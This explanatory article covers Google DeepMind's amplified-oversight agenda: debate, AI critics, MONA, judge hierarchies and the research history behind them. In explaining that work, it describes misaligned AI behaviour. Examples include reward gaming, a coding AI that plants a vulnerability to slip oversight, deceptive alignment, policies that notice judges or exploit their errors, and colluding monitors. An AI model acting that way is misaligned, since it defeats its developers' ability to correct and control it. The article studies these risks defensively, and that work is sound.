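# Amplified oversight in Google DeepMind's 2025 approach to technical AGI safety

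## What did Google DeepMind publish in April 2025, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Amplified oversight is a group of methods in which AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems. The name comes from Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory; others call it scalable oversight. On 2 April 2025, DeepMind published a plan for preventing severe harm from AI. The part of the plan meant to keep very capable AI from acting against its developers' intentions begins with amplified oversight.

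The board game Go illustrates the difficulty. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, and its 37th move in the second game puzzled the professionals watching. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, DeepMind's announcement of the plan, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) put the chance of such a move at 1 in 10,000 and recall that even experts did not realise how good it was. A person asked to rate the move might well have rated it as bad. In Go such an error does little damage, because the game soon produces a winner. There is no such quick test for a drug design or a large change to a company's software. If people train an AI on their own ratings, it learns their errors of judgement too.

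The plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, is 145 pages long, as Axios reported in *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at DeepMind, is the lead author, and his co-authors include Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company. They describe the paper as a research agenda and expect it to change as evidence comes in. Much of it describes work that DeepMind intended to do rather than safeguards already running in its products.

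Most technologies become safer as developers release them in stages, watch what goes wrong and fix it, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls "observe and mitigate". DeepMind thinks this fails for severe harms, defined as incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. The paper cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent, because its scientists had to rule out by theory alone that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. But there is little evidence to guide early action, so some precautions will prove useless or harmful. DeepMind therefore works now on risks it can trace to foreseeable capabilities and leaves more speculative ones until there is more evidence. The paper sets no exact threshold for "severe". A self-driving car crash falls below it and the permanent destruction of humanity lies above it, and DeepMind thinks society should decide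 the cases in between, rather than DeepMind itself.

### Training by reward

A chatbot starts as a language model, a network trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. At that stage it writes fluently but does not reliably do what a user wants. Developers then train it with reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, produces an output and receives a reward, a number meant to track the output's quality. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For some tasks a program can calculate the reward, for example by checking the answer to a sum, but most chatbot responses can't be checked this way.

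Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's preferences instead. Human raters compare several answers to the same request and choose the best one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then use reinforcement learning to train the policy to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This works partly because judging an answer is usually quicker and easier than writing one.

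The overseer is the person or system whose assessment developers use to train or check an AI. A judge is the person or model that scores an output or picks the winner of a debate, in which two AIs argue against each other and earn reward for winning.

RLHF rewards whatever the rater believes is good, which works well enough only while raters can tell good work from bad. Once the policy produces work that raters cannot follow, a correct answer and a merely convincing one may earn the same reward, in which case training does not favor the correct one.

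### What counts as misalignment

The paper defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the intent of its developers, and it uses "knowingly" broadly. Harm counts as knowing if it had an intrinsic reason, meaning a factor that the system could in principle predict because it is present in the system or in its training process. The AI need not be able to put the factor into words. It is enough that researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to detect it. By contrast, if an AI tells a normally funny joke about death to a user who is at a funeral, and nobody has told the AI about the funeral, the paper classes the harm as a mistake because the reason lies in the outside world.

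On this reading, the definition of misalignment is much wider than the popular picture of a scheming machine. It also covers, for example, a model that marks down loan applicants from a minority group. The definition is useful in practice because, if the cause of the harm lies inside the system or its training, examining the system can in principle reveal it.

Google DeepMind traces misalignment to two sources, specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation. In specification gaming, an AI does well by its stated reward or instructions while defeating their purpose. Dragan and colleagues give the example of an AI that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks into the ticketing system to take seats that other people already hold. In goal misgeneralisation, an AI learns a goal that fits the training data but leads to unwanted behaviour in new situations. This can happen even when every reward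 in training was correct, because more than one goal may fit the same rewards.

One of the paper's scenarios combines the two. Developers train an AI to write code from plain-language descriptions. Human programmers review the code, and the AI earns reward according to how many of its pull requests (proposed changes to the software) are deployed. This reward is flawed because a change can pass review and still contain subtle defects that surface later. The AI learns to write efficient code with mediocre tests that are easy to pass, and to take shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice. It also learns the goal of getting pull requests deployed, instead of the intended goal of writing good code. The two goals lead to similar behavior during training, but not after the developers, satisfied with the AI's record, give it wider permissions and less supervision. The AI then deploys a change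 with a hidden vulnerability and uses it to deploy a lot of poor code without any oversight.

Better reviewing would have removed the reward for weak tests, but it would not by itself have determined what the AI does with permissions it never had in training. The plan therefore needs more than good oversight.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" describes deceptive alignment as the most worrying outcome. In this scenario, an AI pursues a long-range goal that it knows its developers do not want and deliberately disempowers people to reach it. This would require specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation, and enough planning ability for the AI to behave as its developers want during training. The paper rates the planning ability as very likely to arise and specification gaming as hard to avoid. The least certain step is whether misgeneralisation will produce undesirable long-range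 goals, which the paper rates anywhere from very unlikely to plausible.

Shah took much the same position in an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin in December 2025. He knew of no argument strong enough to make him expect catastrophic misalignment, but he thought the existing arguments justified a large effort to prevent it. One reason he didn't expect it was that developers were then running reinforcement learning on tasks of a week at most, which he thought was more likely to teach models to seek short-term reward than to pursue goals spanning years.

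### Which systems and which risks

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" focuses on Exceptional AGI, a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. This is the fourth level on a scale from DeepMind's earlier "Levels of AGI" framework. DeepMind's researchers believe that people with AI help can oversee a system moderately more capable than themselves, but they make no such claim for superintelligence, which they leave to later research. They also set aside goal drift, in which a system's aims change as it reasons and learns during use.

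They sort the dangers into four areas according to who, if anyone, means harm.

| Risk area | Source of the harm | Example | Place in the plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | A user who intends it | An attacker uses a model to find flaws in software | Covered |
| Misalignment | An AI that knowingly acts against its developer's intent | The coding system described above | Covered |
| Mistakes | An AI that does not know its output will do harm | A model recommends glue to make cheese stick to pizza | Left out |
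| Structural risks | Many people, organisations and AI systems interacting, with no one intending harm | AI gradually takes over political and economic responsibilities | Left out |

The paper excludes mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, handles them fairly well, and because errors with no adversary behind them seldom cause severe harm. It excludes structural risks, which may be serious, because each needs its own remedy, often a new norm or institution that a single developer cannot supply. The risk areas also overlap. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it steal a copy of itself.

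For misuse, the plan is to test whether a model has dangerous capabilities and, if it does, to keep bad actors from using them. This part of the plan has little to do with amplified oversight. The paper does not cover governance, although it describes governance as at least as important as the technical work, because one developer's precautions achieve little if another races ahead without them.

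### Five assumptions about how AI will develop

Shah and his co-authors expect the current paradigm to continue, with developers getting more capable systems from more computing power, more data and better algorithms. They defend this forecast, which covers about five years, to 2030, and cite an estimate by Sevilla and Roldán that the computation used in the largest training runs grew roughly fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024. If future systems still learn from scored actions, somebody has to score those actions accurately, which is the basic case for amplified oversight. If progress within the paradigm stalled, the danger would be smaller and the plan would matter less. A switch to a very different way of building AI would be a bigger problem, because many of the plan's methods would no longer apply.

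Google DeepMind also sees no reason for progress to stop at human level. In chess, for example, the best program was rated 3643 in 2024, while the highest rating any person has reached is 2882. An overseer who relies on unaided human judgement will therefore fall behind at some point. DeepMind wants oversight to improve along with the systems being overseen, by using the AI itself to help overseers.

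The paper treats a wide range of timelines as plausible, including some in which Exceptional AGI arrives before 2030. In surveys of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the year by which respondents saw an even chance of machines outdoing human workers at every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 one. Because of this uncertainty, the plan favours "anytime" mitigations, which a developer can add to its existing way of building AI when they become necessary. Debate and myopic training (training that looks only a short way ahead) both fit, since researchers can try them on existing language models. The plan therefore leaves out slower research that might give firmer guarantees, such as mathematical proofs about a system's behaviour, though the paper describes that research as worth pursuing.

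DeepMind's leaders have since begun to write as if AGI were close. Legg, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis use the words "As we near AGI" to introduce the DeepMind Institute, which the company launched in September 2026, on the institute's site. Legg still gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report on a Financial Times story. He also disputed statements by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Legg's forecast leaves little time for safety research that needs a decade, though it does not predict when the systems covered by DeepMind's plan will arrive, because the plan concerns "Exceptional" AGI, which is a different threshold.

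*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also treats as a serious possibility that AI will speed up AI research, with each generation helping to build a better one. Overseers might then have very little calendar time to notice a new problem and respond, and safety research would need AI help to keep up.

Their remaining assumption, approximate continuity, makes that prospect more manageable. They expect general capabilities to grow fairly smoothly relative to computing power, data and research effort, even if all three increase very fast. Sudden gains are tolerable if they are not too large, too frequent or too general. If this assumption holds, researchers can test an oversight method on current systems and fix its faults for the next generation, so the method does not have to work on arbitrarily powerful AI from the start.

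Shah repeated the assumption to Wiblin, with a qualification. He thought a sudden jump in capability from one model to the next was unlikely, but that a model's inclination to misbehave could change a good deal between models, because small differences late in training can have large effects. Smooth progress may therefore help overseers predict what the next model will be able to do, but not help them much in predicting how it will choose to act.

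### Where oversight, debate and myopic training fit

Section 6 of the paper describes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first aims to produce an aligned model, and starts with amplified oversight in Section 6.1. Amplified oversight aims to make human feedback as good as it would be if the person understood all the AI's reasons and could reflect without limit. Debate is one of several methods in that section, and the one DeepMind planned to focus on most. Section 6.2 covers how to use the resulting judgements in training.

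Section 6.3 covers robust training, which widens the range of situations a model meets before release and concentrates on those where it fails. Each half of this defence addresses one of the two sources of misalignment. Amplified oversight addresses specification gaming by making it harder for bad work to earn a good score. Robust training addresses the new situations in which a misgeneralised goal would affect the model's behaviour.

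The second line of defence uses monitoring and computer security to limit the damage if a model turns out misaligned anyway.

Myopic training comes later, in Section 6.5.3, as one of several "safer design patterns", which help with safety but are not enough on their own. Many of them also reduce performance. Other examples are training a model to accept correction, removing text about misaligned AI from its training data, and having it reason in words that people can read. Section 6.5.3 covers ways to limit how hard or how far ahead a system optimises. One option is an agent that takes the first action that is good enough. Another is myopic training, in which no update to the model depends on outcomes beyond a short period, so training does not reward a long scheme that succeeds only at the end.

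*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* presents myopic training as a complement to amplified oversight, which is supposed to help the overseer detect and penalise bad behaviour. Myopic training is for cases where the overseer detects nothing, and it works by removing part of the incentive for bad behaviour. Most of the methods in Section 6.5.3 had not been tested in frontier systems when the paper came out. The paper singles out one exception, the combination of myopic training with approval feedback, in which an overseer rewards a step for how sensible it looks in advance.

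That combination is MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Dragan and colleagues name both MONA and debate in the announcement. They introduce MONA there as a way to keep an AI's long-term planning understandable to humans, whereas the paper treats it mainly as protection against undetected cheating. The two accounts are compatible, since a model rewarded only for steps an overseer finds sensible has an incentive to choose steps the overseer can understand.

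## What is amplified oversight, and how would it be used in training?

DeepMind derives amplified oversight from a more ambitious principle, informed oversight. The paper defines misalignment as having its causes inside the system or its training, so an overseer could rule it out by knowing everything the AI knew when it acted and always judging correctly whether to endorse the act. Suppose an AI proposes a plan with harmful side effects and the overseer asks it to list the main ones. The overseer learns of the harm if the AI answers honestly. If the AI hides the harm, a fully informed overseer would still discover the decision to hide it, because that decision takes place inside the system.

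What the AI "knew" includes factors it could not put into words, but not facts it could learn only from the outside world. If an AI designs a new compound that turns out to be destructive in a way the system could not have predicted, even an overseer who knew everything the AI knew would have approved it.

Amplified oversight applies this principle to one AI input and its output at a time. A method succeeds if it leads the human to the verdict they would have reached with full understanding and unlimited reflection, even if they do not understand all of the AI's reasons.

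Even if amplified oversight always judged an AI's behaviour correctly, it would address only specification gaming, leaving goal misgeneralisation to other parts of the plan. Shah and his co-authors also leave open how hard oversight will be. The possibilities range from current methods such as RLHF being largely sufficient to nobody being able to effectively oversee a system with superhuman abilities.

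### From checking answers to criticising the critics

The paper orders the methods by task difficulty. For the easiest tasks, a program can check the answer. Developers can use the result as a reward, or have a model attempt many problems and train it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. No program can check whether a chatbot has given tactful advice, so for such tasks people can write good answers for the model to imitate. Good examples are expensive, and they do not show how much better one answer is than another.

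RLHF deals with both problems, since ratings take less work to produce than written examples and a comparison shows which of two answers is better. But each comparison gives the training process at most one bit of information, however long the rater thought about it.

Shah and his co-authors compare the move from demonstration to rating with the move from P to NP, two classes of problem in the theory of computation. Roughly, a computer can quickly solve the problems in P, and can quickly check a proposed solution to the problems in NP. Some problems appear to be harder than those in either class, and the researchers likewise expect some AI outputs to be too hard for people to check unaided.

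At that point the rater can use an AI critic. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues trained a language model on human-written critiques, and the model's own critiques helped people and other models find faults in texts such as summaries. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues trained models to critique computer code, and raters who used them caught more bugs than raters who worked alone.

The paper's example is an AI that writes legal contracts. Even expert lawyers would need a long time to check a contract of several thousand pages against the client's intentions, so scoring a single training example would be too expensive. Developers could instead train a second AI to find flaws in contracts. This critic only has to point to a few lines, perhaps a clause that lets a supplier leave without notice when the client wanted a fixed term. A person can read those lines and quickly decide whether they defeat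 the client's purpose. If they do, the contract gets a low score, and training makes such clauses less likely.

This works well for flaws that can be shown in a few lines. But a contract can also fail because of interactions among many clauses, and then there may be no short passage that shows the flaw. A critic's failure to find flaws is reassuring only if the critic is good at finding them and has an incentive to report them.

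The critic may also be wrong. It might object to a clause that is harmless because of a definition 900 pages earlier, and a person who read only the quoted lines would give a good contract a low rating. DeepMind proposes having an AI criticise the critique, in this case by quoting the definition. Debate builds on this idea, since each AI can win by exposing the other's errors.

The approach assumes that people find it easier to judge a critique than to produce one. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this with 32 graduates and five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions, drawn mostly from Chinese examinations. Some participants answered a question directly. Others critiqued two people's answers and then gave their own, and others critiqued two of those critiques and also gave an answer. In mathematics, accuracy rose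 from 66% for direct answers to 83% for critiques and 91% for critiques of critiques, in about the same time per question.

Participants at the later levels could draw on more of other people's work, so Wen and colleagues also compared them with majority votes that took similar effort. In mathematics, a vote among critics reached 87%, four points below the critique of critiques. On the other four sets, the critique of critiques had an advantage of between zero and 2.6 points, or fewer than two questions in 64. Reading critiques clearly helped people, but on most of these tasks a second level of criticism was little better than a vote.

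A second experiment came closer to the situation DeepMind has in mind, because the AI was better at the tasks than the people judging it. On harder mathematics questions, the participants scored 44% alone and the language model Qwen2.5-72B scored 63%. People who compared the model's answers scored 69%, and people who compared its critiques scored 70%. Adding another level of critique lowered the score to 66%. AI critics did much worse than people. When the smaller Qwen2.5-14B saw one right and one wrong answer to a question it found hard, it gave the right answer 56% of the time. When both were wrong, it gave the right answer about 1% of the time. These are old, small models, so the result may not hold for current ones, but it shows that a model can answer questions competently and still be a poor critic.

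Recursive methods break the task into parts. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, an AI answers those, and the person combines the answers into a training signal for the hard question. At first, the person does much of the work. In recursive reward modelling, developers use RLHF to train helpers on simpler problems, and the helpers then assist with harder ones. For the contract, one helper might check that definitions are consistent and another might trace the payment terms. The hard part is choosing simpler problems that prepare the helpers for the real one. In October 2025, DeepMind researchers listed both methods in *Human-AI Complementarity* among those that nobody had yet evaluated on realistic tasks.

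### Why DeepMind chose debate over better generalisation

Most of these methods need the AI to put its reasons into words, which the paper acknowledges will not always be possible. A sound judgement may rest on statistical patterns in a huge dataset, or on a concept the AI learned from experience that has no short description in ordinary language. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has an intuitive grasp of them that far exceeds any person's. A system like that might be right but lose an argument because it could not explain its reasons. The paper says amplified oversight should take such reasons into account, but does not explain how.

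One alternative, weak-to-strong supervision, avoids the need for explanations by accepting that human feedback will be flawed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes it as training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. Researchers hope the strong model will learn the intended task without also learning the weaker model's errors. They try to encourage this weak-to-strong generalisation by changing the model's architecture, its training objective or the algorithm that updates it.

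DeepMind objects that nobody has a good theory of how to make such changes in a way that guarantees the model will generalise as intended. Its researchers are currently more hopeful about improving the feedback through debate than about controlling generalisation well enough to rely on it, though this judgement could change. They can study debate mathematically before superhuman systems exist, and they can already test parts of it with present language models.

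Another alternative is to look for the truth inside the model. In 2022 Burns and colleagues trained a probe to give consistent verdicts on a statement and its negation, without using labels for which was true. The probe sometimes separated true statements from false ones. In 2023 Farquhar and colleagues showed that arbitrary features can satisfy the same consistency test, and that in practice the probes detected whatever feature was most prominent in the data. A probe that passes the test may therefore be detecting something other than what the model believes to be true.

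### Making expensive judgements go further

In training, the overseer's verdict becomes a reward. The researcher Beth Barnes told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that a single debate would give no particular reason to believe its answer. Debate is meant to supply the right training signal, so that a model trained to win many debates should learn to argue honestly. Shah has pointed out that much of the research runs debates without training the debaters, whereas the theory describes how debaters behave after training has brought them to an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy.

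DeepMind intends to keep people involved in training, evaluation and monitoring, and to delegate more to AI as people come to trust it. The exact form of human involvement is an open question. No developer could afford to have people carefully judge everything a powerful model does. A small number of human judgments may be enough to make the model behave well on average, but it could still fail badly in rare situations that training never covered.

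The plan is for less resource-intensive AI systems to do most of the oversight. During training, such a system acts as a judge and scores the policy's outputs. Once the policy is in use, the system acts as a monitor and checks for dangerous actions. Developers can train a judge to imitate verdicts from the full amplified oversight process, or give a general-purpose language model written rules to apply.

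A judge that uses fewer resources than full oversight will make more errors, and it will usually be weaker than the policy it scores, so it has to identify the cases it may get wrong. Dragan and colleagues write that when a monitor is uncertain about an action, it should either reject the action or flag it for further review. For this to work, the judge's uncertainty should be well calibrated, so that about one in ten of the actions it rates as 10% likely to be harmful are harmful. Language models are unreliable at reporting their own uncertainty. Researchers have tried training them to state it in words, checking whether their answers stay the same when the question changes slightly, and estimating it from their internal activity. The policy may also detect that a judge is assessing it and change its behaviour, a problem that most work on uncertainty does not have to consider.

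The paper proposes a hierarchy of judges in which each level passes suspicious or unclear cases to a better and more expensive one. An invented example shows how this could save money. Suppose an AI takes 1,000,100 actions in a day, 100 of them harmful. A cheap filter passes on 95 of the harmful actions and 2% of the harmless ones. A better judge reads those 20,095 actions and passes on 90 of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. Full amplified oversight then has to decide only 1,090 cases.

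| Level (invented figures) | Actions examined | Harmful actions among them | Cost per action | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap filter | 1,000,100 | 100 | $0.0001 | $100 |
| Better judge | 20,095 | 95 | $0.01 | $201 |
| Full amplified oversight | 1,090 | 90 | $20 | $21,800 |

The total is about $22,100, compared with $20 million for full oversight of every action. But ten harmful actions get through, and improving the last level would not catch them because they never reach it. This is why the paper calls for high recall at the first level, meaning it misses very few harmful actions, even if most of its alarms are false. In this example, doubling the filter's false alarms would roughly double the total cost, because the last level accounts for nearly all of it.

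Missing an instance of misbehaviour matters less if the policy misbehaves repeatedly, because a judge that catches it half the time probably still provides enough training signal to remove it. If the misbehaviour is a single irreversible act, the judge has only one chance to catch it.

There is also some evidence against relying on weak AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3%, based on their prior beliefs, to 57.6%. When the judges were language models, no method tested for combining several judges significantly improved the group's accuracy, even as more judges were added. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable to debate as a source of rewards, as its title indicates. A developer who wants to replace human judges with a cheap model would need to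 test it on the kind of work it will score.

### Keeping the judges honest

A judge could also be misaligned and choose not to report a policy's bad behaviour. DeepMind's first answer is bootstrapping, in which developers use the previous generation of AI, already aligned, to judge the next. If that previous generation really is aligned, it should try its best to judge well.

Bootstrapping is less useful for the second line of defence, which has to limit the damage when alignment has failed, because there the developers cannot assume that the judge is trustworthy. They can check whether the judge is able to collude with the policy, and they can test it on artificial examples of bad behaviour that closely resemble real ones. These tests are informative because a judge can protect a particular bad behaviour only by consistently failing to flag it.

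A long chain of generations also depends on whether each system can oversee the next. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a 2025 comparison of oversight in four games. Debate had the highest success rate of the four for a given gap in skill between overseer and overseen, but success in every game fell as the overseen system became stronger. Bootstrapping should therefore be safer when each generation is only slightly stronger than the last, which is one reason DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity is important.

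Developers can also use judges in adversarial training, where they search for inputs on which the policy behaves badly and train it to behave well on them. The judge helps find these inputs and scores the policy's responses, or passes difficult cases to a stronger overseer. The search can be automated, but the training may fix only the failures that are easiest to find. Training hard against an imperfect judge also encourages the policy to exploit the judge's errors.

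So when bad behaviour seems to disappear during training, the policy may have become aligned, or it may have learned to misbehave in ways the judge cannot detect. DeepMind's general rule is to use different techniques for training a model and for checking it afterwards. For example, if developers want to inspect the model's internal activity after training, it may be wise not to give the judge the same tools during training. Otherwise the policy might learn to pass the inspection, making the later check much less useful. The monitor can generally use the same techniques as the pre-release checks, because developers do not train the model against it.

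### Does the method assume that the AI is already aligned?

DeepMind's researchers also posted a summary of the paper on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI alignment. One commenter objected that amplified oversight seemed to assume alignment in many places, for instance by supposing that developers could give a judge or a debater the goal of finding the truth. The commenter also pitied the human judges, saying that people cannot settle even very obvious debates among themselves.

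Shah replied that developers do not need to give debaters an honest goal. They need to set up a game in which honesty wins, so that a debater whose only goal is to win will still tell the truth. He said that theorems about such games come close to showing this, on assumptions about the models' capabilities rather than their goals. But he said the theorems often show only that honesty is always a winning strategy, not that it is the only one. He also accepted that training may not produce the behaviour the theory predicts. These qualifications are serious, because if a dishonest strategy also wins, training could settle on it.

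Shah agreed that the method assumes a judge who wants the truth, and did not think this a terrible assumption. The commenter accepted it for human judges but called it wild for AI judges. The commenter also thought bootstrapping did not help, because no fully aligned model exists to start from, and each generation would be at most as well aligned as the one before, and probably less. Shah thought alignment could either improve or worsen from one generation to the next. It might improve because a more powerful model can be better at finding inputs on which a model would misbehave, so developers could train its successor on a wider variety of situations. This depends on the more powerful model making an honest effort to find those inputs.

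The commenter also doubted that debate could work for agents, which act step by step and do not present a complete plan for approval, and asked whether developers would have to keep stopping the agent to hold another debate. Shah answered that they could hold the debate afterwards. This is enough for training, because the reward can be given after the task ends. But a later debate cannot undo an action in the real world, and Shah said he would expect debates about deployed systems to serve as audits. Developers would then rely largely on monitors that are faster and use less compute to prevent harm in time, and the commenter expected these to become too easy to fool. Shah agreed that this was a danger to track, but wanted a more detailed argument than that the monitors could fail.

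Much of the disagreement was about RLHF. The commenter saw amplified oversight as RLHF with extra steps, and thought RLHF already did not work. Shah replied that it does work currently. The commenter called this the crux and argued that RLHF only hides problems without fixing them. In the commenter's view, users can still get trained models to break their rules fairly easily, and capable agents will search for unlikely actions that score well, regardless of what their developers intended. The commenter could not think of any result on current systems that would show the method carrying over to AGI, whereas DeepMind's plan relies on testing methods on current systems and correcting them as capabilities grow.

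## Where did the agenda come from?

Debate began at OpenAI, where Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. In their version, two AIs take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Their first experiment was very small and used an image classifier in place of the human judge. OpenAI's announcement, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), came out on 3 May with a web interface where people could try the debate game.

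Until then, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had worked on such methods through thought experiments and small mathematical models. Irving recalled in AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022) that they turned to language models because the methods involved talking problems through with people. He also hired Beth Barnes to test debate with human debaters. Irving told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that she found and fixed flaws in the rules until the work stalled on the problem of obfuscated arguments. A debater could win with a long, complicated argument containing a false step that neither side could find.

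### DeepMind's own starting point

In November 2018, Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind published a different proposal in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They suggested first learning from a user's feedback what the user wants, then training an agent to achieve it. They assumed that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate a result than to produce it. For work that people cannot evaluate alone, they proposed recursive reward modelling, in which agents trained on easier tasks help the user judge harder ones.

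"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" gives the example of an AI that writes fantasy novels. A person would have to read a whole book to give a single score, so training would take a great deal of human time. The developers therefore first train an assistant to summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these tasks is simpler than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them, so ordinary human feedback is enough to train the assistant. The person then uses the assistant's reports to score each novel, and those scores are used to train the novel-writing AI. In general, the first agent, A₁, learns from unaided human feedback, and each later agent, Aₖ, learns from feedback that a person gives with the help of Aₖ₋₁.

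The assistant's reports have to cover everything that matters. If nobody checks whether the dialogue is good, training doesn't push the novelist to make it good, and the novelist may write whatever dialogue raises its score on other things. Leike and colleagues suggested having one agent propose a list of things to check and another look for omissions. They left open whether mistakes by one agent would cause larger mistakes in the next. If developers could keep the errors within bounds, they could argue by induction that the whole chain is safe, since the first agent is aligned and each aligned agent helps to produce an aligned successor.

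The proposal resembles debate in its logical form. In ordinary reward modelling, an agent proposes a behaviour x and the user checks whether it is acceptable, which resembles the formula ∃x φ(x), "there is an x for which φ is true". Adding a helper gives ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), "there is an x such that φ is true for every y". For the novel, x could be the manuscript and y a criticism of it, with φ true if the manuscript survives the criticism. Each further level of help adds another alternation between "there is" and "for every". Leike and colleagues credited the comparison with complexity theory to Irving and his co-authors, and noted that the agents could be copies of one model playing against each other.

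They also found a case where their second assumption fails. If the answer to a question is just yes or no, checking it may be as hard as working it out. Asking for an explanation helps, because explanations are usually easier to check than to produce. But a person may still accept a bad explanation. Debate addresses this by giving a second AI a reason to point out the explanation's flaws.

### Irving's team at DeepMind

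Irving led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and later the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. He was at DeepMind by March 2022, when he and his colleagues there published GopherCite.

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained GopherCite, a version of DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher, to support its answers with quotations. The system sent each question to Google Search, read the resulting pages, and wrote an answer followed by a passage from one of them. The software limited what the model could write inside the quotation marks, so the passage had to match the source word for word. Raters marked whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quote was enough to show it was true, then chose the better of two answers. The researchers used these choices to train GopherCite by RLHF.

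Raters judged GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that asked for explanations. These figures rose to 90% and 80% when the system declined to answer the third of the questions for which its confidence was lowest. But a quote can support a false answer, and Menick and colleagues found that GopherCite could quote misleading passages even from authoritative sources. Their method also did not guarantee that the model had based its answer on the quoted passage. They suggested debate as one way to discourage misleading quotes.

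Irving had wanted GopherCite partly as a component for debate. A debate breaks a claim into smaller claims until it reaches facts that the judge can check, and few interesting questions come down to facts everyone knows. Quotations greatly increase the number of facts a judge can check. His earlier work on summarising articles had also persuaded him that AIs needed to look things up. He had chosen summarisation because it seemed to depend only on the article, but good summaries used outside knowledge, for example to explain jargon or convert currencies.

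DeepMind's next system, Sparrow, was a chatbot that quoted evidence and was trained on more specific human feedback. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, September 2022) describes how the researchers replaced a general question about good behaviour with 23 rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. Each rater received one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and reported whether it had. One reward model learned to predict these verdicts, others learned which responses raters preferred, and the researchers trained Sparrow on both. Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of the conversations in which people tried to make it. When it gave evidence for a factual answer, the evidence supported the answer 78% of the time. Glaese and colleagues named debate as a possible next step, with agents arguing for and against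 their own earlier outputs.

Sparrow also showed that good feedback on one kind of task may do little to improve behaviour on another. The team had trained it mainly to answer factual questions, where it was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. Irving told 80,000 Hours that when they added some training on poetry, it still behaved well on factual questions but would readily write horrible racist poems. He gave this as one reason he trusts generalisation less than many people at AI companies do.

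In another project from this period, one copy of Gopher wrote questions designed to make a second copy misbehave, and a classifier identified the failures. Irving called this a very primitive version of the self-play in debate, since only the attacking model learned.

*DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams* (Shah and Irving, May 2022) advertised jobs on the two teams that then worked on these problems. The Alignment Team ran many small projects to look for new approaches. Irving's Scalable Alignment Team ran fewer, and tried to get the most promising approaches working on DeepMind's strongest models. Its approach was to have AI critique itself. It planned to help people supervise AI, make an AI's explanations match its actual reasoning, and search for failures that do not occur in normal use. Helping supervisors would not be enough by itself, because an AI could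 decide first and invent a justification afterwards. A faithful record of the AI's reasoning would not be enough either, because it might run to terabytes. Both together would still miss rare failures.

Irving told AXRP in July 2022 that the team was still working towards the full debate system, with long debates over several rounds, and that most of the major uncertainties remained. He was confident that future models would critique themselves, but less sure about the rest of the scheme. Under the original rules, the judge stayed silent until the end. He now thought judges had to be able to ask questions and say what they currently believed, so that the debaters could correct misunderstandings.

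Irving left DeepMind in December 2023, according to his essay *Reflections on AISI*, and started at the UK government's AI Safety Institute in April 2024. The institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, and that too few people worked on coordination between companies and governments. He also wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he felt uneasy doing safety work that might speed up AI progress. He has since left the institute and co-founded Resolution, which researches how to align superintelligence.

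### How debate became the main method

A month before Irving left, DeepMind had a new theoretical result in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). The proof in the 2018 debate paper had assumed perfect debaters, which real AI systems are not. The new paper gives rules under which an honest debater with limited computing power can beat a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. The debater arguing for the correct answer can therefore expect the higher reward, which gives a theoretical reason to train models by having them debate each other. DeepMind's team thought this still fell short of what it needed and kept working on the theory.

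In August 2024 the team posted a summary of its recent work, which listed amplified oversight as one of its three "big bets" of the previous 18 months. The other two were testing for dangerous capabilities and mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. All the amplified oversight work described in the summary was on debate.

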